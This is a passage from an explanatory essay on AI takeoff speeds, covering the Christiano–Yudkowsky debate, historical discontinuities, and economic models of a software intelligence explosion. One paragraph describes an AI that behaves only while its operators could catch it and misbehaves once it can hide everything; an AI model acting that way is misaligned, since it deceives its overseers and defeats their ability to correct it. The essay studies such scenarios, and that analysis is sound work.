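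Although Hanson expects gradual growth, he predicts in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth and will probably not be much like us. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he proposes that workers could insure themselves against automation by buying claims on stocks, bonds and real estate that pay out only if robots take most jobs. His suggested trigger is a fall in the share of people in the labor force from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years.

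### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect gradual change for different reasons. They set out their view in a 2025 essay and continue it in a newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, whose tagline calls AI "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

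Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process by which people and organizations change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. A hospital has to test a system before trusting it with patients, and a developer of self-driving cars has to learn from real roads, where mistakes can kill people. A better model may shorten some of this work, but it can't reduce a five-year medical trial to a week.

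Hanson also expects delays from customers and regulators, but in his scenario they postpone the start of a very fast economy, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI and spend a growing share of their work supervising it, while Hanson expects machines to replace most human labor eventually.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is easier to refute than Hanson's. If AI took over most jobs within ten years and many competing firms shared the gains, they would be wrong about the pace, but Hanson could still be right that no single project would outgrow the rest of the world.

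## Christiano's case for fast but continuous progress

Christiano expects AI to transform the economy much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but without the jump that Yudkowsky predicts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called this a "slow takeoff", a misleading name because most of the change could still happen within a few years. His claim was mainly about the time before superintelligence. If weaker systems are already changing the world when the very powerful ones arrive, AI matters sooner than it would in a sudden takeoff. But he sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

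### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He adds that this AI would also transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

Christiano expects progress to be continuous because people would profit from building weaker AI first. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train a weaker AI that could still transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. A jump could happen only if everyone missed that opportunity. The argument is strongest in fields where many people are trying to make progress, and Christiano expects bumpier progress where few are.

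Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in a September 2021 chat and then argued with Christiano directly. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he accepts that there is always some kind of precursor, and gives the example of Fermi's pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect, and asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. Amazon is a weak example, since its rivals may be small because Amazon took their customers, however good their websites were. The pile is a better example because it produced hardly any power when it was almost critical.

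### The doubling test

Christiano stated his view as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted that it will double over eight years before it first doubles over two. In each case, the longer interval has to end before the shorter one begins. Otherwise the prediction would automatically come true in a growing economy, because any year in which output doubled would lie inside a four-year interval in which it also doubled.

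Output that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles in T years when (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1. This gives:

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the current pace) | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano expects several years of economic growth averaging about 19% before the first year of 100%. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay around 5% until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He is willing to count an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as the one-year doubling, and says no four-year doubling will come before it.

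Christiano's confidence comes partly from economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Each doubling took at least a third as long as the one before, so a jump from doubling in 25 years to doubling in one year would be new. The most recent doublings have slowed to 20 years or more, and the older figures are rough.

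Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies past technologies for clues about AI, checked whether the pattern had ever failed. He found a near miss in the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled without having doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then shrunk, so he didn't count the case as a violation.

The test is awkward because, as the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI can improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms everything. A comment on the post works out when this would happen if AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output.

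If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, AI output takes four years to grow from about 1 to 100, and total output rises from 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling. The next year, AI output grows from 100 to 300 and total output from 200 to 400, which is the first one-year doubling, so Christiano's prediction narrowly comes true.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, taking the total from 112.5 to 225. Total output grew by only about 12.5% over the previous four years, so the prediction fails even though AI output grew just as smoothly as before. The test therefore depends on speed as well as continuity, and in this simple model the dividing line is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. Kokotajlo argues more broadly in *Against GDP as a metric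 for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people rely too much on world output for both purposes.

### Replies to four arguments for a jump

Much of Christiano's essay responds to arguments for expecting a jump. One is based on the leap from apes to humans, and Christiano objects that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, so sales shoot up overnight when it does. Christiano doesn't expect AI companies to overlook such an easy gain.

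Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look somewhat different when designers aim for general ability, but he thinks the human case still shows what kinds of minds are possible. Natural selection changed relatively few genes, and a brain suited to chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear plants. AI developers could find a similar change that improves ability in many subjects at once. Christiano's reply works only if they find such changes early, while their systems are still weak. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the reply critically and moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

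Christiano thinks it is historically uncommon for a technology to lack just one key ingredient, which is a second reason given for expecting a jump in AI. He also thinks past AI applications owed relatively little to key insights. He accepts that a single project may suddenly start working once its programmers learn the right trick, but the leading projects have already used the easy ones. He thinks the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helped significantly but wasn't a huge jump compared with continuing to make models bigger.

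Christiano responds to the self-improvement argument by saying he expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Yudkowsky pointed again to Fermi's reactor, where a tiny change made the chain reaction self-sustaining, and suggested that the mediocre stage could last a month, or an hour.

Christiano thinks this leaves out human researchers, who are already improving AI. An AI that joins in adds to their work, and at some point people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people alone would. The pace might double again in six months, and again three months after that. He asks why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when it could overtake them as soon as it improved AI about as fast as they did.

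If successive doublings took 12, 6, 3 months and so on, they would all fit into two years, so Christiano's scenario also includes an explosion. Unlike in foom, people would first have a year or two in which AI visibly speeds up research. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that this is more plausible than a sudden threshold. In some laboratories, interns already do much of the work and depend on a brilliant professor for the rest, and an AI could similarly do two-thirds of the research. As an exception, Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI for AI research and then one day change their minds.

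Christiano also rejects the remaining argument, that AI might be nearly useless until it crosses some threshold, such as being able to learn anything a person can. He says this amounts to thinking of early AI as a disabled human who gradually recovers. He expects designers to build general learning ability into their systems as soon as it is worth having, even if this makes them slow or expensive, so the first general systems will be weak. Similarly, he argues that by the time a company fully automates a process, the last people in it will be adding little to its output, so removing them will change little.

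Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the first general systems will be weak, but he doesn't see why they would stay weak for years, since their builders could give an exciting prototype a hundred times more computing power. He also describes a threshold that better engineering wouldn't smooth out. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. Once it can hide everything, it can misbehave without being caught, so its behavior changes suddenly even if its abilities have grown steadily. The earlier systems could still be useful, though, so this threatens the doubling test only if their usefulness doesn't show up in economic output.

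### Where trends break

Yudkowsky thinks regulation will often keep better AI from speeding up economic growth. He said that designing a vaccine already takes a day, and that most of the remaining time goes to getting permission to sell it. He argued that better AI wouldn't help much with that until it could get around governments altogether. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and data centers leave plenty of room for growth, and that at least one country would probably build them.

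In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky's main example of a broken trend was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He said it added little to existing AI methods but played far better than earlier programs. Christiano thought the jump amounted to a few years of progress, and that it came from a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He didn't expect a similar jump in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He estimated that spending on AI research at the time was around $10 billion a year. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if cumulative spending of $100 billion were followed by $1 trillion in a single year.

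In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether the arrival of neural networks produced a noticeable jump in the quality of chess programs. The Astral Codex Ten essay treats AlphaGo as a real discontinuity and chess programs as an example of steady improvement. Go and chess thus support opposite sides of the debate, and Christiano attributes the difference to how much effort each game attracted.

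Yudkowsky doubted that investors would explore the possible approaches so thoroughly. Plenty of people were spending money on ways to travel when the Wright brothers built an airplane, and on weapons when physicists built the atomic bomb. He thinks inventors often succeed by trying something slightly different from what everyone else is funding. The first dangerous AI might likewise be a strange prototype that cost $1 billion, built before anyone had spent $100 million on the same approach. Christiano's argument depends on investors recognizing the promising approaches early, and Yudkowsky thinks Christiano assumed this without showing it.

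They also disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it an impressive demonstration that was still almost useless, and expected its value to start below $10 million a year and perhaps double annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, but he was willing to consider betting on "literally anything else".

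This was typical of their difficulty in finding a bet. Christiano kept proposing revenue, investment and economic growth, because he expects them to rise steadily. Yudkowsky expects regulation to hold them down, so he didn't predict sudden jumps in them, and his view allows for ordinary trends until shortly before the world ends. Christiano suggested betting on world output growing 10% in one year, but noted that Yudkowsky couldn't win that bet until the world ended. Yudkowsky said such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, as long as it wasn't a recovery from the pandemic.

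Yudkowsky later objected that even a smooth graph may not show when a dangerous ability will appear. A model may get steadily better at predicting text, but nobody knows which score corresponds to inventing a superweapon. Christiano offered to forecast jobs, revenue or any current benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to propose another measure if he disliked those. This was a fair demand, because if a theory allows almost any result before the end, its supporters can't claim AlphaGo as a successful prediction, as Christiano told him. The theory could still be right about the end. They eventually bet on the mathematics olympiad, which tests how quickly AI learns to solve hard problems and has little to do with world output.

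### Jumps in past technologies

History offers some evidence on how often trends break. AI Impacts (2015) began collecting cases of sudden technological progress to help judge whether AI would see any, and last updated the collection in 2021. According to *Discontinuous Progress*, the group wanted researchers to check technologies that others had already called discontinuous, and considered Go programs a particularly important case. *Discover* magazine reported that AI Impacts also offered $50 to $500 for examples.

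The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so its size depends on the curve they fit to the earlier data. A jump from 100 to 400 equals 150 years of progress if the record had been rising by 2 a year, but only about 70 if it had been growing by 2% a year. For older technologies, the researchers often had trouble establishing the earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth at least 100. A jump is "robust" if it clearly departs from the past trend. The researchers did 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and found:

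- 20 trends with at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 of which had a large one
- 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them large
- 63 events behind those jumps, since one event can affect several trends
- 10 events that caused a large, robust jump

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that each advanced some measure of progress by more than another century on the earlier trend would have. Another five events caused moderate robust jumps, and the remaining 48 were less clear.

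Ten is a small number for a search that deliberately looked for jumps, and 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of even ten years, which favors Christiano's view. But jumps of more than a century do happen, so Yudkowsky's side can fairly answer that nobody should treat smooth progress as a law. Neither side can turn the count into a probability for AI, because the researchers didn't choose their cases at random.

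The count also doesn't show whether the jumps came in fields where many people were already working. That often depends on how broadly the field is defined. When the first atomic bomb exploded, governments had been spending heavily on weapons for centuries but had been working on fission for only a few years. Yudkowsky can therefore cite the bomb as a jump in a crowded field, though Christiano can reply that the field was new.

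## The case for a software intelligence explosion, and the case that it fizzles

Past jumps in technologies such as ships and bombs are only a loose guide to AI, because AI could help design its successors and those technologies could not. Since 2023, economists and AI researchers have modeled this feedback directly. They ask how much a given amount of research improves AI, and how quickly further research gets harder.

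Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He treated AI progress as growth in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so doubling software efficiency helps about as much as doubling the number of chips. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the research, which leads to better software and better chips. Takeoff in this model is continuous, as Christiano expected, and its speed depends on the model's inputs.

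In one version of the feedback, AI systems improve their own algorithms, training methods and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. Davidson called this a "software-only singularity", and most people now call it a software intelligence explosion. It is the closest the economic models come to Yudkowsky's foom, because progress doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. It doesn't require a sudden breakthrough, because ordinary improvements would be enough if each one sped up the next.

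### What r measures

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider an AI system that can replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company. They argue that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more of these systems than there are leading human researchers, so progress would speed up at once. It would keep speeding up only if better software added research capacity faster than the remaining improvements got harder to find.

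The returns to software research, r, combine these two effects into the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. After software doubles, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for it to double again, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the same chips can now run twice as many researchers, who do the work twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

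If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones go as follows:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14.5 months | about 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 days | about 6 months |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months, although real software would reach some limit first. At r = 0.7, the process fizzles, but efficiency still rises eightfold in about the first four months. The same rise takes just under three months at r = 1.2, so an observer could have trouble telling the two cases apart early on.

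The same threshold is present in Yudkowsky's equation dy/dt = m·y^p, where p equals 2 − 1/r and passes 1 exactly when r does. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows where it comes from, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labor and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, growth slows down. If AI does the research on a fixed quantity of chips C, however, L becomes C × A. This raises the total exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if that exponent is above 1, which is the case when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is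 above 1.

The table assumes λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling times shrink or grow more slowly, but the threshold stays at r = 1.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

One way to estimate r is to compare past software progress with the research that went into it. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that by 2017, image recognition programs needed an eighteenth of the computing power that equally good programs had needed in 2012. Their efficiency had doubled a little over four times in five years. For image recognition, r was above 1 if cumulative research effort grew less than 18-fold over the same period.

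They compared rates of progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. They therefore think r is more likely than not to be above 1. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because efficiency is only one kind of improvement. For example, they ask how to measure the progress from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which was much better at conversation.

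If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of both and assume that effort triples every year. By one estimate, efficiency also triples every year, which makes r equal to 1. By another, it grows tenfold, which gives about 2.1. A third estimate is only 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, which gives 0.4 to 0.8. These estimates don't all cover the same parts of AI development, so they don't show whether r is above or below the threshold.

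### Experiments need chips

While laboratories were hiring researchers, they were buying far more chips for experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would multiply while the supply of chips stayed the same. An r estimated from headcount alone could therefore be much too high.

How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose chips and researchers have equal weight, and a laboratory gets a million times as many researchers but no more chips. Its effective research effort rises about 250,000-fold if σ is 2, but doesn't quite double if σ is 0.5.

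Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, the shortage of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require each improvement to make further ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that r exceeds 1.

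They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing power is a good substitute for people, companies should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The result depended on how they counted computing power:

| What researchers work with | Estimated σ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | Extra thinking can largely replace it |
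| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Extra thinking can hardly replace them |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

The answers differ because computing power got much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. A unit of computing power became cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies shifted their spending toward it. But a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, so the same shift in spending suggests that companies couldn't do without these experiments.

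Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. They have somewhat better data for the version that uses raw computing power, but if that version were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. This fixes the number of full-size experiments, which is a serious weakness in a study of how companies choose that number. Getting the ratio wrong would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but it may well have changed.

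Evidence from other industries gives the skeptics some support. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of how easily inputs to AI research can replace one another, but that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often hard to substitute.

In the middle case, σ is exactly 1. More researchers always help, but an explosion requires r to exceed 1 divided by the weight of thinking in research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives chips a weight of about two-thirds, according to a summary of the post. That leaves one-third for thinking, so r has to exceed 3, and on their figures it falls short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research generally, because labor accounts for about 70% of R&D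 spending. With that weight, an r above about 1.4 would be enough.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. This works if small experiments are informative. If researchers need experiments as large as the newest model, the number they can run depends on how they divide their chips between experiments and training, and better algorithms don't change that.

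AI researchers might get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. A laboratory that can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this ability doesn't remove the bottleneck if it stays fixed, so AI would have to keep getting better at it.

The estimates may also not apply to changes this large. With σ at 0.5, a million times more chips wouldn't quite double research effort either, which is hard to believe given how much laboratories have learned from larger experiments. σ probably varies with the balance between chips and researchers. In an online discussion of the estimates, Whitfill wrote that if σ falls over time, there may be "a foom for a bit" before the process fizzles.

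Training runs may create a similar bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They give an extreme example, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory gets more training compute.

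But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. So the past bias toward large runs doesn't prove that progress would stop without more chips.

The supply of chips would probably grow, since more capable AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on computing. This could keep progress accelerating even if software alone couldn't, but it would take longer and would no longer be a software intelligence explosion.

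### When the easy improvements run out

The value of r already accounts for research getting harder, so this isn't a separate objection. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers, and in this scenario AI would provide them. A stronger objection is that r may fall along the way, because AI quickly uses up the improvements it is good at finding.

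Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found cheap speedups at first but made hardly any progress after the first few thousand dollars, while spending on human labor kept bringing improvements for longer. The experiment covered one kind of task and the agents' results came from a single run, so later models may do better. It is still evidence that running more copies of the same agent is a poor substitute for better ideas.

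Some parts of AI software also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Improving one step may leave another as the bottleneck. If two necessary steps each take half of the computing power and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others.

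The discussion of r so far has assumed that AI researchers grow in number but keep the same abilities. Ord calls this a labor explosion and treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also do research into making itself smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both greater efficiency, which provides more AI labor for tasks AI can already do, and greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, extra AI labor helps less and less as long as people still have to do some of them. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so its results don't address that objection.

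### How long each round takes

An improved AI can't help with research until someone has trained it, and training can take months. Eth and Davidson accept that this would slow progress, but they expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs too, which could allow acceleration to continue.

The equations for r treat improvement as continuous, but in practice a system has to help build its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

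Suppose each round of improvement takes three months. If AI doubles its ability every round, it becomes 16 times as capable in a year. If it squares its ability every round, starting from 2, it reaches 65,536 in a year. Repeated squaring eventually overtakes any exponential, but ability is still finite after any number of years because only finitely many rounds have taken place.

Ord proves that ability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time each generation takes shrinks toward zero fast enough. If generations took 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into six months, and ability would become infinite even if each generation added only one point. Generations of 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on also shrink toward zero, but too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

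Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum above zero. An AI might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and new chipmaking machinery can take decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of the work. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as generations got shorter, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this delay and allows for part of each potential gain being lost during development.

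Ord's result still allows for an intelligence explosion. He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects infinite ability, and a rise from 2 to 65,536 in a year, almost 33,000-fold, would be an explosion by any ordinary standard. He points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

The result is a stronger objection to extrapolation. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating but not necessarily heading toward infinity. For the same reason, an r above 1 over a few years of data can't establish how far an explosion would go.

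### Two estimates from September 2026

In September 2026, two sets of calculations put the current feedback below the level needed to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, wrote in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where that threshold is 1, its current strength is about 0.1 to 0.2. An initial gain of 10 points would then lead to another 1 to 2 points, followed by smaller and smaller gains, for a total of about 11 to 12.5 points.

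Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time, and their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. Naam used the ECI score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate that its 80% horizon on METR's tasks is around four hours. He acknowledges that the tasks are different, but a 16-fold gap suggests that benchmarks make AI look much more useful for research than it is.

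These short horizons are good evidence that AI can't yet do AI research alone, but weaker evidence about what would happen once it could. Naam's forecast depends on his assumption that diminishing returns would continue even then, barring a major conceptual breakthrough.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to get the strength of the feedback. The first is the return to research, r, which they set at 1. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The third is the effect of capability on research effort. To keep the process going, a gain of 4.5 points has to roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

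There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining quantity, which is how much each point actually adds to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the required 15%. The authors think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably even lower.

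The answer is sensitive to these inputs, as one can see by putting other numbers into the same formula:

| Assumption | Strength of the feedback (self-sustaining above 1) |
|---|---|
| The paper's figures | about 0.6 |
| Productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | about 0.3 |
| Productivity rose 1.4-fold | about 0.14 |
| Productivity quadrupled, and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | about 1.2 |
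| Productivity quadrupled, with the whole gain coming in the last 8 points | about 1.1 |

The paper cites a METR survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. With those figures, the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, close to Naam's estimate. The two verdicts could therefore differ mostly over how much AI helps researchers today.

The table's last row matters because 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That growth suggests the agents are becoming more valuable, but it also means research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which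 would lower r.

The paper also distinguishes narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might improve rapidly at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but more slowly at work that is harder to check. The feedback could then sustain itself inside AI laboratories while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly.

Coauthors Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and described it as a first draft. They listed many ways in which an acceleration could fizzle but found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

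## Few insights, or accumulated content and compute

Models of a software intelligence explosion measure how fast AI software improves, but include little detail about the source of the improvement, which could be a few deep ideas, many small refinements or better data. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the source in 2008 because a huge stock of knowledge, unlike a few insights, would probably have to come from the whole economy.

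Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that good architecture came from deep insights. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he once estimated that about ten insights were missing, and elsewhere said there might be only one or two important ones.

Hanson thought that powerful insights into architecture were rare, and that a mind is capable mainly because of its content, the facts and skills it has accumulated. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. Land in New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, yet nobody fully understands why it works so well. People don't worry that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that outcompetes all the others, because a good city depends on getting thousands of details right. Hanson expected minds to improve gradually too.

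In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that a better architecture let humans overtake other animals that had been around for millions of years longer. Hanson imagined a group of people with better brains living in a forest, cut off from everyone else, and thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had accumulated so much more. The two claims are compatible, since a mind may need both a good design and a lot of knowledge.

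### Cyc

Hanson's main example of a system built on content was Cyc. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written EURISKO, the self-modifying program that stalled. He concluded that AI programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He thought people should enter common knowledge by hand until a program has enough to read and ask questions on its own. In Cyc, a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" links an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers. If Cyc also contains the fact that engineers are adults, it can infer that Bob is an adult.

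Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI program with a meaningless code and seeing what the program could still do. IBM's chess program Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc would contain only statements that one code has some coded relation to another, and Yudkowsky thought hardly any real knowledge would remain beyond a little arithmetic and logic.

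Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky replied that one can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without teaching it any geography. Hanson pointed out that computers already did many things chimpanzees couldn't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good first step toward stronger abilities.

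In his volume with Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would try to import Cyc's knowledge. By 2011 he had conceded that Cyc might hold too little information, or hold it in the wrong format. According to the later review, the most advanced systems have not needed it. Cyc now has about 25 million statements and apparently still has customers. It gives them conclusions they can check step by step, but machine learning does almost everything else better.

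Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Its failure is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but weaker evidence against Hanson's broader claim that a capable mind needs a lot of content. A language model also starts with text converted into arbitrary codes. It learns from the patterns in that text much of what Lenat's staff had to enter one statement at a time.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from expert games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *More AI self training victories* (2017), a blog post, reports that AlphaGo Zero completed nearly five million games in three days. The program then beat an earlier version 100 games to none, using four of Google's specialized AI chips while the earlier version used 48.

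Two days after the announcement, Yudkowsky claimed the result as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero played better without any of the Go tactics people had developed over centuries, and that it was simple enough for one laboratory to build without buying components from a wider market. He thought others couldn't easily copy it, because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. He also stressed how fast it had learned.

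Hanson replied that this was very little evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. He wanted evidence from systems with broad abilities, and the best example available, the human brain, looks complex.

Go is also unusually easy to learn without people. A computer can generate any number of games by playing against itself, and the rules determine who won. Medical researchers have no comparable way to find out whether a drug works. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and asked Hanson's side to state explicitly that facts about the real world are hard to learn even for a very fast mind, so that later evidence could count against the assumption.

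In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes AlphaZero as able to learn any two-player strategy game, given the rules and "copious hardware". The method was no longer limited to a single game, but it still needed a perfect simulator. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map, started by learning from human games.

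Training AlphaGo Zero also took far more computing power than the four chips used in the match could provide. Five million games in three days is about 19 per second. If each move takes 0.4 seconds, as the blog post calculates, and a game lasts 200 moves, around 1,500 games have to run at once. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do without human knowledge, but it replaced that knowledge with a great deal of computing.

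### Language models and the Bitter Lesson

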